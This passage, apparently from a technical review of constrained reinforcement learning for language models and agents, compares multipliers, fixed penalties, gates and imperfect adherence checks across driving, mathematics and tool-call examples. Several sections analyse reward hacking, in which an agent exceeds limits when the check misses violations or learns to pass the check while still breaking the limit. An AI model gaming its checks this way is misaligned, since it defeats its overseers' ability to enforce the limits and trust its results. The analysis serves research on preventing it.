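The first experiment uses a 10 by 10 grid of tiles. The agent starts at a random position and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. Lava covers 20% of the tiles, and stepping on it counts as a violation. The agent's battery also loses 5% of its charge per step, and letting it fall below 10% is another violation. The agent can recharge by staying in place. Girgis and colleagues set the threshold for both violations at 1% and trained each method five times, for 512,000 episodes per run.

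In the reported curves, when the program added the terms before normalizing, both violation rates fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When it normalized first, the rates rose toward the 1% allowance as the multipliers adjusted, and results varied less between runs. In a separate test with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated lava visits when the program added first. Normalizing first gave more gradual control, and the agent reached the goal more often.

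Adding first led to fewer violations than the allowance permits, which a requester may welcome, but it also lowered task success. The result was a stricter trade-off than the one the developer chose when setting the allowance.

#### Driving

The second experiment trains a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. The main reward is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort. Three constraints each require 99% compliance: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, and driving in the correct direction. The table shows violation rates and progress on 450 difficult real scenes, followed by the overall score on those scenes and on 5,462 synthetic ones.

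| Training | Collision | Off drivable area | Wrong direction | Progress | Score, real | Score, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Multiplicative score as reward | 10.3% | 20.0% | 5.3% | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Fixed tuned weights, normalize first | 6.8% | 23.5% | 2.9% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers, add first | 4.5% | 11.3% | 1.3% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
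| Multipliers, normalize first | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.6% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

PPO is an older algorithm that, unlike GRPO, trains a second network to predict rewards. It had the fewest collisions and the best synthetic score, but made the least progress.

Adjustable multipliers clearly beat the fixed weights, and normalizing before adding cut departures from the drivable area by about a third compared with the reverse order. But neither GRPO version met any of the 99% targets on these scenes. When adding came first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero, yet progress kept increasing and violations stayed above the allowed level.

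When the program normalized first, compliance with the drivable area improved within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, collisions became more frequent and their multiplier rose sharply. Normalizing first therefore made the policy respond to the multipliers, but compliance with one constraint could still worsen while another improved.

#### Mathematics

The third experiment uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and reverses the usual roles: the main reward favors short answers, and correctness is a constraint. Answers must also have the right format and contain a valid integer, each 99% of the time. Girgis and colleagues required three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, to answer 75%, 90% and 95% of the problems correctly. The table shows the share of correct answers, with average length in tokens in brackets.

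| Model | Required | PPO with multipliers | GDPO | Multipliers, add first | Multipliers, normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 60.4% (347) | 62.9% (297) | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) |
| 3B | 90% | 64.2% (753) | 77.0% (330) | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) |
| 7B | 95% | 89.1% (328) | 76.8% (127) | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) |

Normalizing first gave more correct answers than GDPO or adding first at every size. At 7B, the other two GRPO methods produced much shorter answers and lost more than ten points of accuracy. When normalizing first, format violations were 4.7%, 1.3% and 1.1%, and invalid integers were 3.4%, 0.6% and 0.4%.

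Girgis and colleagues say that the models met every threshold on the training problems, and they describe the shift on other problems as small. For correctness, though, the gap was four to ten points. A developer who needs a certain rate in deployment should therefore measure it on new tasks and may need to set a stricter threshold in training.

They also warn that a threshold may be impossible to meet. Since their multipliers share a fixed total, an unreachable constraint can take weight away from the main reward and the other constraints, and training can stall.

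### LACONIC: a budget for response length

Response length is easier to constrain than most forms of adherence because a program can count it exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximize correctness while keeping the average response within a budget of *B* tokens. If the average length in a batch is $\bar L$, the multiplier update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\Big(\Lambda,\; \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B} - 1\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

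where η is the step size and Λ a ceiling. A response of length *L* then earns its task reward minus $\lambda\max(0, L/B - 1)$. The multiplier responds to the plain average, so short responses still make room for long ones, but the penalty applies only to responses over the budget.

The textbook method uses a linear cost, which also rewards responses for being shorter than the budget. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried this with a small mathematics model. Its accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%, and its responses shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, but a run that stopped during the collapse would have been useless.

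If a response can have at most $L_{\max}$ tokens, setting the ceiling Λ at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$ ensures that a correct answer, however long, never scores below a wrong one. Such a ceiling suits a preference for brevity but not the ten-call cap, because it would guarantee that an overstep scores at least as high as a shortfall. For a strict limit like that cap, the multiplier must be able to rise above the break-even weight.

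Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained three models with a maximum response length of about 4,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with average length in brackets.

| Model and budget | Before training | GRPO | LACONIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 2,000 | 51.1% (5,176) | 48.4% (3,484) | 50.3% (2,462) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 1,500 | 46.7% (9,940) | 44.5% (4,892) | 44.6% (2,914) |
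| Qwen3-8B, 1,000 | not reported | 55.0% (2,042) | 52.2% (1,096) |

LACONIC produced much shorter responses than GRPO. It lost no accuracy on the two smaller models and 2.8 points on the largest. Average test length exceeded the budget for all three models and was almost twice the budget for the second. Test responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long, and some benchmarks were much harder than others.

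During training, the average length quickly dropped below the budget and then stayed near it. The multiplier rose while responses were too long and fell toward zero when they were short enough, at which point the update became ordinary GRPO. Changing the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 barely affected the final model. With a budget of 1,500 on DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 48.3% and length from 2,055 to 2,123 tokens.

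A comparison with fixed penalties supports using an adjustable one. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, LACONIC reached 47.1% accuracy at 1,643 tokens. A fixed penalty of 0.05 gave 41.5% at 1,528 tokens, while penalties of 0.01 and 0.001 gave slightly lower accuracy than LACONIC and much longer responses. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried only these three values, so a better fixed penalty may exist.

Their convergence proof doesn't explain this stability. It assumes that the policy is optimal for each multiplier before the multiplier changes, which removes the delay that causes overshoot. It also assumes that average length changes gradually with the multiplier, and requires a smaller step size when length changes faster. In the ten-call example, the best policy switches from always exceeding the cap to never exceeding it at a multiplier of 0.4, so no step size meets this condition. Length can change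 a little at a time, which may be one reason the method works well for controlling it.

### A fixed penalty that is large enough

A developer can also drop the multiplier update. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues object that adjusting the multiplier takes careful tuning and guarantees the constraint only on average over training, while a developer deploys one final model. They instead maximize

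$$J_R - \lambda\,\max(0,\; J_C - d)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost, *d* the allowed cost and λ a fixed number. The penalty applies only to the excess over the allowance. This differs from the fixed penalty in a weighted sum, which charges for every breach.

A large enough λ keeps any violation of the constraint small. A policy that meets the constraint incurs no penalty, so the best policy under the new objective must score at least as high as the best compliant one. It can exceed the allowance only if its extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the extra reward is at most 1, so the excess is at most 1/λ. Pandit and colleagues state the general condition as λ ≥ $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward and ε is the excess the developer will tolerate.

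Keeping the excess below one percentage point would therefore take a penalty of 100. The ten-call agent needs a much smaller penalty. On easy jobs, any penalty above 0.4 makes it use exactly its 10% allowance, and when half the jobs are hard, any penalty above 0.85 does the same. The adjustable multiplier settles at these values. A developer who sets a fixed penalty without knowing them has to search for them or choose a penalty far larger than necessary.

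A large penalty can also destabilize training, because it switches off completely when the average cost meets the allowance. In the slow-learning version of the ten-call example, a fixed penalty of 1 would send adherence from 70% to 100%, then to 60% once the penalty switched off, then back to 100%, and so on. The theorem describes the best policy under the objective but doesn't show that training will find it.

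In practice, Pandit and colleagues tried several penalty values and chose a moderate one instead of $R_{\max}$. They therefore still had to do a simpler form of the tuning they wanted to avoid, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the models they trained.

They compared their model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts that included attempts to bypass safety training. Counting a tie as half a win, human reviewers preferred their model's answers 59.5% of the time for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness. Against two other safety-trained models, the harmlessness results were almost even, at 51.9% and 51.3%. On 120 unseen attacks, their model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the cost model that judged the answers had also supplied the training signal.

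The comparison with Safe RLHF also changes both the penalty and the cost model. Pandit and colleagues replaced the old cost model, which had often rated harmless answers as unsafe because they contained words such as "dangerous". On a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, the old cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's answers and the new one scored 0.91, close to the human score of 0.89. A difference this large in the training signal could explain much of the improvement even if the fixed penalty contributed nothing.

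## What happens when the adherence check is wrong

The calculations so far assumed a perfect adherence check. Real checks miss some violations and flag some compliant runs. Suppose the check on the ten-call cap catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant runs, whether or not the run finished the job. Suppose also that the agent never exceeds the cap by accident. The table gives the average reward under a fixed penalty *w* for each flagged run, and under a gate that rewards success only if the run isn't flagged.

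| What the agent does | Easy job, penalty | Hard job, penalty | Easy job, gate | Hard job, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exceeds the cap | 0.9 − 0.8*w* | 0.9 − 0.8*w* | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| makes an honest attempt | 0.5 − 0.05*w* | 0.05 − 0.05*w* | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| does nothing | −0.05*w* | −0.05*w* | 0 | 0 |

### The fixed penalty has to rise

On an easy job, the honest attempt beats exceeding the cap when 0.5 − 0.05*w* > 0.9 − 0.8*w*. This simplifies to 0.75*w* > 0.4, so the penalty must be above 0.53, compared with 0.40 for a perfect check. If *s* is the success rate of an honest attempt, *e* that of a run that exceeds the cap, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false flags, the condition is

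$$w > \frac{e-s}{d-f}$$

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's index, or *J*. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze GRPO with a yes-or-no reward from a faulty grader. They find that the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses is proportional to *J*. The model improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Their code-generation experiments with a three-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal at zero.

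Their theory predicts that noise only slows learning as long as *J* is positive, but it covers a single reward with nothing competing against it. When task success favors the opposite behavior, a lower *J* can also change which behavior earns the most reward. On easy jobs, a penalty of 0.45 makes honest attempts the best choice with a perfect check, but exceeding the cap is the best choice with this imperfect one.

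False flags can also push the agent toward doing nothing. The table assumes that the check flags idle runs as often as honest attempts, so the two lose the same amount. But if the false flags come from, for example, a program that counts automatic retries as new calls, idle runs are never flagged. The honest attempt then beats doing nothing only if the penalty *w* is below *s*/*f*, which is 10 on easy jobs and 1 on hard ones. On hard jobs, *w* must also be above 1.13 to deter violations, so no penalty makes the honest attempt the best choice.

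### The gate fails first on hard jobs

Under the gate, an honest attempt at an easy job earns 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, while exceeding the cap earns 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the agent does much better by complying. On a hard job, an honest attempt earns only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Exceeding the cap still earns 0.18, so the agent's best choice is to exceed it on every hard job.

To reverse this, the reward for undetected violations, 0.9(1 − *d*), must fall below 0.0475, which takes a detection rate of about 95%. In general the gate needs

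$$d > 1 - \frac{s\,(1-f)}{e}$$

The next table compares the two methods as honest attempts become less likely to succeed.

| Success rate of an honest attempt | Penalty needed at 80% detection | Detection needed by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.93 | 79% |
| 5% | 1.13 | 95% |
| 1% | 1.19 | 99% |

The gate therefore depends most on detecting violations where the tasks are hardest. A violation that the check misses earns the full reward, and one that it catches loses only that reward. A fixed penalty can be larger than the reward, which offsets the gains from violations the check misses. In this example, the penalty never has to exceed 1.2, however hard the task.

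In the earlier group of four runs at a hard job, only the run that exceeded the cap finished. If the adherence check misses that violation, the run gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as with no gate.

The remedy from the file-deletion example, a small penalty *c* outside the gate, also works here if it applies to every flagged run. On hard jobs, the honest attempt then has the higher expected reward if 0.0475 − 0.05*c* > 0.18 − 0.8*c*, which requires *c* above about 0.18. Even if idle runs are never falsely flagged, the honest attempt is still better than doing nothing as long as *c* is below 0.95.

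### A constraint on flagged runs

With constrained optimization, the developer can measure only the share of flagged runs, so the 10% allowance applies to that share. If the agent exceeds the cap on a share *v* of its jobs, the share of flagged runs is

$$0.8\,v + 0.05\,(1-v) = 0.05 + 0.75\,v$$

Setting the flagged rate, 0.8*v* + 0.05(1 − *v*), to 0.10 gives a true violation rate *v* of 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. False flags use up about half the allowance, and on easy jobs the agent finishes 52.7% instead of 54%. With no false flags, 0.8*v* = 0.10 and the true violation rate would be 12.5%. Missed violations raise the true rate and false flags lower it, so at 80% detection it stays within 10% only if the check wrongly flags at least 2.2% of compliant runs.

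If the check flagged 12% of compliant runs, even an agent that never exceeded the cap would miss the target, and the multiplier would keep rising. A developer who knows both error rates can avoid this by adjusting the allowance. For a true violation rate of 10%, the flagged share should be 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%.

A policy can also learn to pass the check while still exceeding the limit, so the detection rate may fall during training. Suppose it falls to 40% and the false-flag rate stays at 5%. Under the constraint, 10% of runs are still flagged, but the true violation rate on easy jobs rises to 0.05/0.35, about 14%. The multiplier partly compensates by rising from 0.53 to 1.14. A fixed penalty of 0.6, which was enough at 80% detection, no longer deters any violations. The gate also fails on easy jobs, because exceeding the cap now earns 0.54, while an honest attempt earns 0.475.

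### Correcting the score when the error rates are known

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) rescales a noisy score so that its average matches the true one. Let $\tilde R_{\text{adh}}$ be 1 for a run without a flag and 0 for a flagged run. The corrected score is

$$\hat R_{\text{adh}} = \frac{\tilde R_{\text{adh}} - (1-d)}{d-f}$$

With 80% detection and 5% false flags, the corrected score is 1.07 for an unflagged run and −0.27 for a flagged one. The difference is 1.33, so in a weighted sum the correction has the same effect as raising the penalty from 0.40 to 0.53. The correction also fixes the gate, in which the developer multiplies task success by the score. Exceeding the cap then earns 0.9 × (0.2 × 1.07 − 0.8 × 0.27) on average, which is zero, and an honest attempt at a hard job earns 0.05, as with a perfect check.

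The paper's experiments test correct answers in mathematics, not adherence. Averaged over six benchmarks, corrected training scored close to training on clean rewards when 10% of wrong answers were accepted and 20% of right answers were rejected. The method needs accurate error rates, and those rates must not depend on anything else the agent does. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that a related correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

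### Program checks and judge models

The survey collects measured error rates, mostly for correctness checks. The table restates some of them as rates of missed failures and false flags, and gives the resulting *J*.

| Check | Failures missed | False flags | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Judge model, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge model, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
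| Weak judge model, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The last two rows measure agreement with a panel of stronger models, not correctness. The science judge performs similarly to the check in the ten-call example, so 80% detection is a realistic figure for a weak judge.

Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting good ones, while judge models mostly err by accepting bad ones, though Gupta and Joshi list exceptions to both. Errors can also be more common on hard problems. One grader without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If an adherence check had a 49% false-flag rate on the ten-call agent's hard jobs, the gate would need to detect about 97% of violations.

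Code and judge models are each better at checking different kinds of instructions. *VerIF* (2025) tested both on pairs of responses, where the check had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. Code was more accurate on length, format and keywords, and a judge model was more accurate on style and content. The paper recommends using each where it is more accurate.

Agents benefit from combining a judge model with code checks on the same run. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter agent with three different rewards and tested it on a tool-calling benchmark. The agent scored 51.9 with rewards from a judge model, 55.7 with rewards from code that inspects changes to a database, and 64.5 with rewards from a judge that was also given the code's findings. The code alone sometimes rejected good runs because the simulated environments had faults.

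*SEQUOR* (2026) tests judge models for the two kinds of error separately. It pairs 500 constraints with 500 tasks and uses model-written answers, one that keeps each constraint and one that deliberately breaks it. It concludes that models can judge adherence reliably, but deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than violations by an agent rewarded in training for evading the check.

Even when a program checks constraints without error, training on its checks alone can make answers less useful, because the program doesn't check how well they serve the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models in five configurations using only program checks. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a judge's rating of how well the answers served the request fell from 4.5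 to 3.0 out of 10. When they added a small bonus for answers that the untrained model would find about as likely for the bare request, constraint satisfaction reached 34.6% and the rating was 4.6.

### A classifier for each constraint

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, train a small classifier to replace the judge model. They add constraints to an instruction one at a time and have a model answer each version. They label each answer as meeting the constraint just added, and the answer to the previous version as breaking it. The classifier learns from these automatic labels to estimate the probability that a response meets a given constraint. During GRPO training, programs check the constraints that code can verify, the classifier scores the others, and the reward is the average over all constraints.

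The classifier was 85.3% accurate on held-out data, and a version trained on human labels reached 86.1%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed violations from false flags. If the test data had equal numbers of kept and broken constraints, *J* was about 0.71, and the penalty on an easy job would have to exceed 0.57. If the classifier made both errors at the same rate, it would flag almost 15% of compliant runs, and no agent could meet a 10% limit on flagged runs.

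Ren and colleagues also compared the classifier with QwQ-32B, a much larger judge model, by training the same seven-billion-parameter model with each. Agreement is 100 times the rank correlation with human rankings of responses to instructions with four constraints.

| Check used in training | Agreement | Time | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
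| QwQ-32B, one mark per constraint | 78.0 | 25.3 s | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one mark per instruction | 76.7 | 23.0 s | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Classifier | 62.7 | 0.2 s | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The classifier agreed with people much less than QwQ-32B did, yet the model trained with it scored higher on two of the three benchmarks than the one trained with QwQ-32B giving a single mark per instruction. The sparse reward seems to have hurt training more than the less accurate one. When QwQ-32B gave one mark per constraint, it did better than the classifier on every benchmark, by 0.8 to 4 points, but took over 100 times as long. Replacing the programs with the classifier lowered scores on all five reported benchmarks by 1.7 to 6.9 points, which again supports using code wherever it can do the check.

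In these experiments, breaking a constraint never helped the model finish a task. The results show that an 85% accurate check can teach a model to follow instructions, but not that it can keep the model from breaking a constraint when doing so would earn more task reward.

### A constraint learned from demonstrations

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), the training program infers the constraint from examples. An agent moves through a five-by-five grid described in text and must reach the far corner without entering a danger cell. Partway through training, a second danger cell appears. The program learns from safe and unsafe example routes to estimate the probability that each move breaks the constraint. It subtracts half that estimate from the agent's reward, and that weight stays fixed.

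The learned function made both kinds of error. After the second cell appeared, it gave high probabilities to moves into either cell, though not always close to 1, and slightly raised probabilities to some harmless moves. Chua and colleagues report no accuracy figure. The table shows how DistilBERT, a small language model, performed as the agent in ten trials before the change.

| Constraint | Share of safe successes | Violations per episode |
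|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| Learned from examples | 0.20 | 0 |
| Written by hand | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The paper presents the zero violations as a success, but the agent reached the goal less often than with no constraint, and far less often than with the handwritten one. The results after the change were similar. An overly strict check could be the cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A simpler agent without a language model had fewer violations with the learned constraint than with the handwritten one, but succeeded in only about a fifth of episodes with either.

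### Training with a judge that makes mistakes

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how noisy rewards affect GRPO on short programming problems. Qwen3-8B's average reward on real unit tests was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 with clean rewards. When they randomly reversed the rewards of whole groups, scores late in training stayed within one point of clean training at rates up to 20%, and fell about two points below it at 30%. The confidence intervals allow larger losses.

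Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at an error rate *p* the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the true one and keeps the correct sign for *p* below 0.5. Errors on single runs do more damage because they scramble the ranking within the group. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups gave a peak of 0.891, and reversing single runs gave 0.864. An adherence check that makes errors on individual logs resembles the single-run case.

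Plesner and colleagues then had a judge model predict the test results. The trained model peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. They ran each judge only once.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They recommend measuring both of the judge's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. With a gate, the runs most worth auditing are unflagged successes on hard jobs. If the ten-call agent exceeded the cap on half of its hard jobs and attempted the rest honestly, 79% of its rewarded runs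 on hard jobs would be violations.

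## Measuring the performance cost of respecting limits

If 79% of an agent's rewarded runs on hard jobs exceeded the cap, as in the last example, preventing such runs will sharply cut its success rate. The requester loses nothing, because they never allowed those runs. To measure how much adherence reduces performance, a developer has to separate this intended drop from the loss of legitimate work.

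Training an agent to respect limits can reduce its legitimate work in three ways. The agent may do less on tasks where no limit applies, or on tasks that it could complete within the limit. It may refuse or ask questions when it already has permission. It may also need more training to reach the same level of performance.

### Successes that were never allowed

The ten-call agent shows how misleading the raw success rate can be. The table assumes that half the jobs are easy and half are hard, and that honest attempts accidentally exceed the cap 10% of the time.

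| Training | Jobs finished | Jobs over the cap | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed penalty of 0.6 | 70% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 25% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Hard gate | 27.5% | 10% | 24.75% |

Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 1 cuts the share of finished jobs by 45 points. All of the lost completions had exceeded the cap, so the share of safe completions does not change. That share is 2.25 points higher with the gate than with either penalty, because the gate's agent attempts the hard jobs that the others skip or finish by exceeding the cap.

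Measuring safe completions can't replace measuring the breach rate, however. The agent with a penalty of 0.6 completes as much legitimate work as the one with a penalty of 1, but it exceeds the cap eleven times as often.

### A test for each kind of loss

The most direct test, which Shen used, pairs each task with an otherwise identical version that authorizes more. Suppose the second version raises the cap from ten calls to thirty. An agent that uses the higher cap finishes 90% of the tasks. One that has learned to stop at ten calls regardless of the prompt finishes 27.5%, a loss of 62.5 percentage points of permitted work. Shen's model lost only about 3%.

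On the restricted half of each pair, the measure is safe completion, compared with what a reference solution achieves inside the limit.

To measure needless caution, a developer needs test tasks that the requester has permitted, including some that resemble forbidden ones. The developer should count refusals and questions separately, because a question delays the work but a refusal ends it. A question is needless if the prompt already contains the answer. For example, the agent in the paired test above has no need to ask about an eleventh call if its cap is thirty, though asking is sensible if the cap is ten.

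General-ability benchmarks test whether the training damaged skills unrelated to limits. The scores should be compared with those of a model trained for the same number of steps on task reward alone, because any further training can change them. In the LACONIC experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a length-limited model on mathematics and tested it on three benchmarks of general knowledge and logic. It averaged 31.7%, compared with 32.3% for ordinary GRPO, and used 44% fewer tokens.

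Learning speed needs a separate curve of safe completions against the number of runs sampled in training. Time per step is a poor substitute. LACONIC's steps took 19% less time than GRPO's and used 22% less GPU memory because its responses were shorter. A strict gate can take as little time per step as any other reward and still need far more steps if most groups contain no rewarded run.

### One setting per method can mislead

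Each method has a setting (the weight, the severity of the gate or the required adherence rate) that trades task success against adherence. A comparison that tries only one setting per method can't show whether a difference comes from the method or the setting. The next table compares a fixed penalty with an adjustable one for the same ten-call agent. Each cell gives the share of jobs finished, then the share of jobs that went over the cap.

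| Settings compared | Fixed penalty | Adjustable penalty | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.6, required adherence 90% | 70%, 55% | 29.5%, 10% | fixed |
| Penalty 1, required adherence 80% | 25%, 5% | 38.5%, 20% | adjustable |
| Penalty 1, required adherence 95% | 25%, 5% | 25%, 5% | neither |

A different method looks better in each of the first two rows, and both times it is the one that broke the cap more often. In the last row, the methods have the same breach rate and the same results on everything else. A fair comparison requires training each method at several settings, plotting legitimate work against breach rate, and comparing the curves at equal breach rates.

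LACONIC is a real example that uses response length instead of a breach rate. Liu and colleagues trained the same small mathematics model with four token budgets and with several other length-control methods. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Efficient-Reasoning (fixed penalty) | 47.2% | 3,277 |
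| ThinkPrune (repeated shortening) | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| L1-Max (reward for meeting a target length) | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

If LACONIC had been tested only at a budget of 1,000 tokens, ThinkPrune would have looked more accurate but longer, and neither would have been clearly better. At a budget of 2,000, LACONIC is both shorter and more accurate than ThinkPrune, though by only 0.6 points of accuracy. L1-Max is shorter than LACONIC at a budget of 2,000, but at 1,500 LACONIC is shorter than L1-Max and 2.9 points more accurate. The comparison is still uneven because LACONIC was tested at several budgets and each of the other methods at only one setting. A different penalty might have given Efficient-Reasoning a better balance of accuracy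 and length.

Two or three settings may not be enough to draw a curve. When Rownak and colleagues tried five penalty sizes between 100 and 1,000 on their vehicle controller, the share of trips that met the battery target did not rise or fall steadily with the penalty. They used one random seed, so some of the unevenness may be chance, which is a reason to repeat each setting with other seeds.

Tracing a full curve for a language model takes many training runs. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, agents keep separate estimates of future reward and future constraint cost and combine them with a multiplier each time they choose an action. Researchers can therefore vary the multiplier after training and trace the whole curve from one model. GRPO combines both signals in a single policy, so the balance between them can't be adjusted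 this way after training.

### Studies that run several methods on the same tasks

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares all three families in driving tests, training the same model with a product reward, with tuned fixed weights and with adjustable multipliers. On difficult real scenes, the model trained with multipliers had the best overall score but made less progress along the route than the other two.

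It isn't possible to tell how much of the lost progress was legitimate, because a car can also make progress by cutting across a pavement. Comparing progress only on scenes where both models kept every limit would show how much was. Each method was also tested at only one setting, so the experiment shows only that these multipliers beat these weights and this product. Testing each method across a range of settings might narrow the gap.

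The widest comparison covers nine methods, none of them a gate. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small language models to be correct, concise and clear at once. Five of the methods, including fixed weights and an adjustable Lagrangian multiplier, combine the rewards, and the other four combine the gradients of the separate objectives. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate on MATH-500, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same procedure, only fixed weights lost accuracy, and seven methods, including the Lagrangian, improved all three objectives. Accuracy also fell on all the larger models except Qwen3-8B-Base.

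The adjustable multiplier beat fixed weights on one model but failed, as they did, on another. A developer who tested only one model could have reached either conclusion. These objectives are style preferences, and answering correctly never required breaking a rule, so the drop in accuracy was a real loss in performance.

Lu and Jiang explain the losses with a covariance law. For a small update with step size η, the average reward on objective *m* changes by

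$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

where *s* is the combined score and the covariance is taken over the model's own responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. If responses with a high combined score tend to be worse on objective *m*, that objective gets worse. This is the same sign test as the negative share in the training log, where a penalized breach still became more likely. Their method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. Compared with fixed weights, it raised final accuracy on MATH-500 from 35.8% to 43.5%.

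Applying this remedy to a requester limit would be risky. Suppose the ten-call agent exceeds the cap on half of its hard jobs and attempts the rest honestly, with no slips. The variance of success is then about 0.249, and its covariance with breaking the cap is about 0.213. Under a penalty *w*, the covariance of success with the reward is 0.249 − 0.213*w*, which is negative when *w* is above about 1.17. The success rate then falls, as it should, because most of the successes break the cap. A controller that protected raw success would respond by raising the weight on success, which would bring the breaches back, so it would have to protect safe completions instead.

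*CAPO* (2026) plots task accuracy against the margin on the worst constraint, which is a suitable way to show the cost of respecting limits. Its method rewrites an agent's system prompt, using an adjustable multiplier for each constraint, and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Prompt searches with fixed weights and a version of GRPO with fixed penalties failed to satisfy the constraints across task domains, whereas the adjustable version moved prompts into the permitted region. This agrees with Safe RLHF's comparison against seven fixed weights. HIPO reported results for the two single-signal extremes and one threshold between them, which show a trade-off but not whether another method would do better.

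### Instruction following and reasoning ability

Ordinary instruction-following training may also reduce general ability, and here scores are available to check. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models trained for reasoning tend to follow complex instructions badly, while models tuned for instructions reason less well. The paper uses GRPO with the same mix of program checks and a small classifier as the group's work on learned constraint checks.

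The training set contains instructions with one to five constraints, plus 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions. For an instruction, the reward is the average score over its constraints. For a mathematics or science question, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward for a single response therefore measures constraint following or correctness, but not both, and the method balances the two through the mixture of tasks.

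| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 83.9 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

General ability is the average score on six benchmarks of science, mathematics, logic and knowledge. The averages show no cost, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores on individual benchmarks changed. It lost 1.3 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 2.7 on the 2025 AIME, and gained 2.4 on a logic benchmark. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so even the larger loss is less than one problem.

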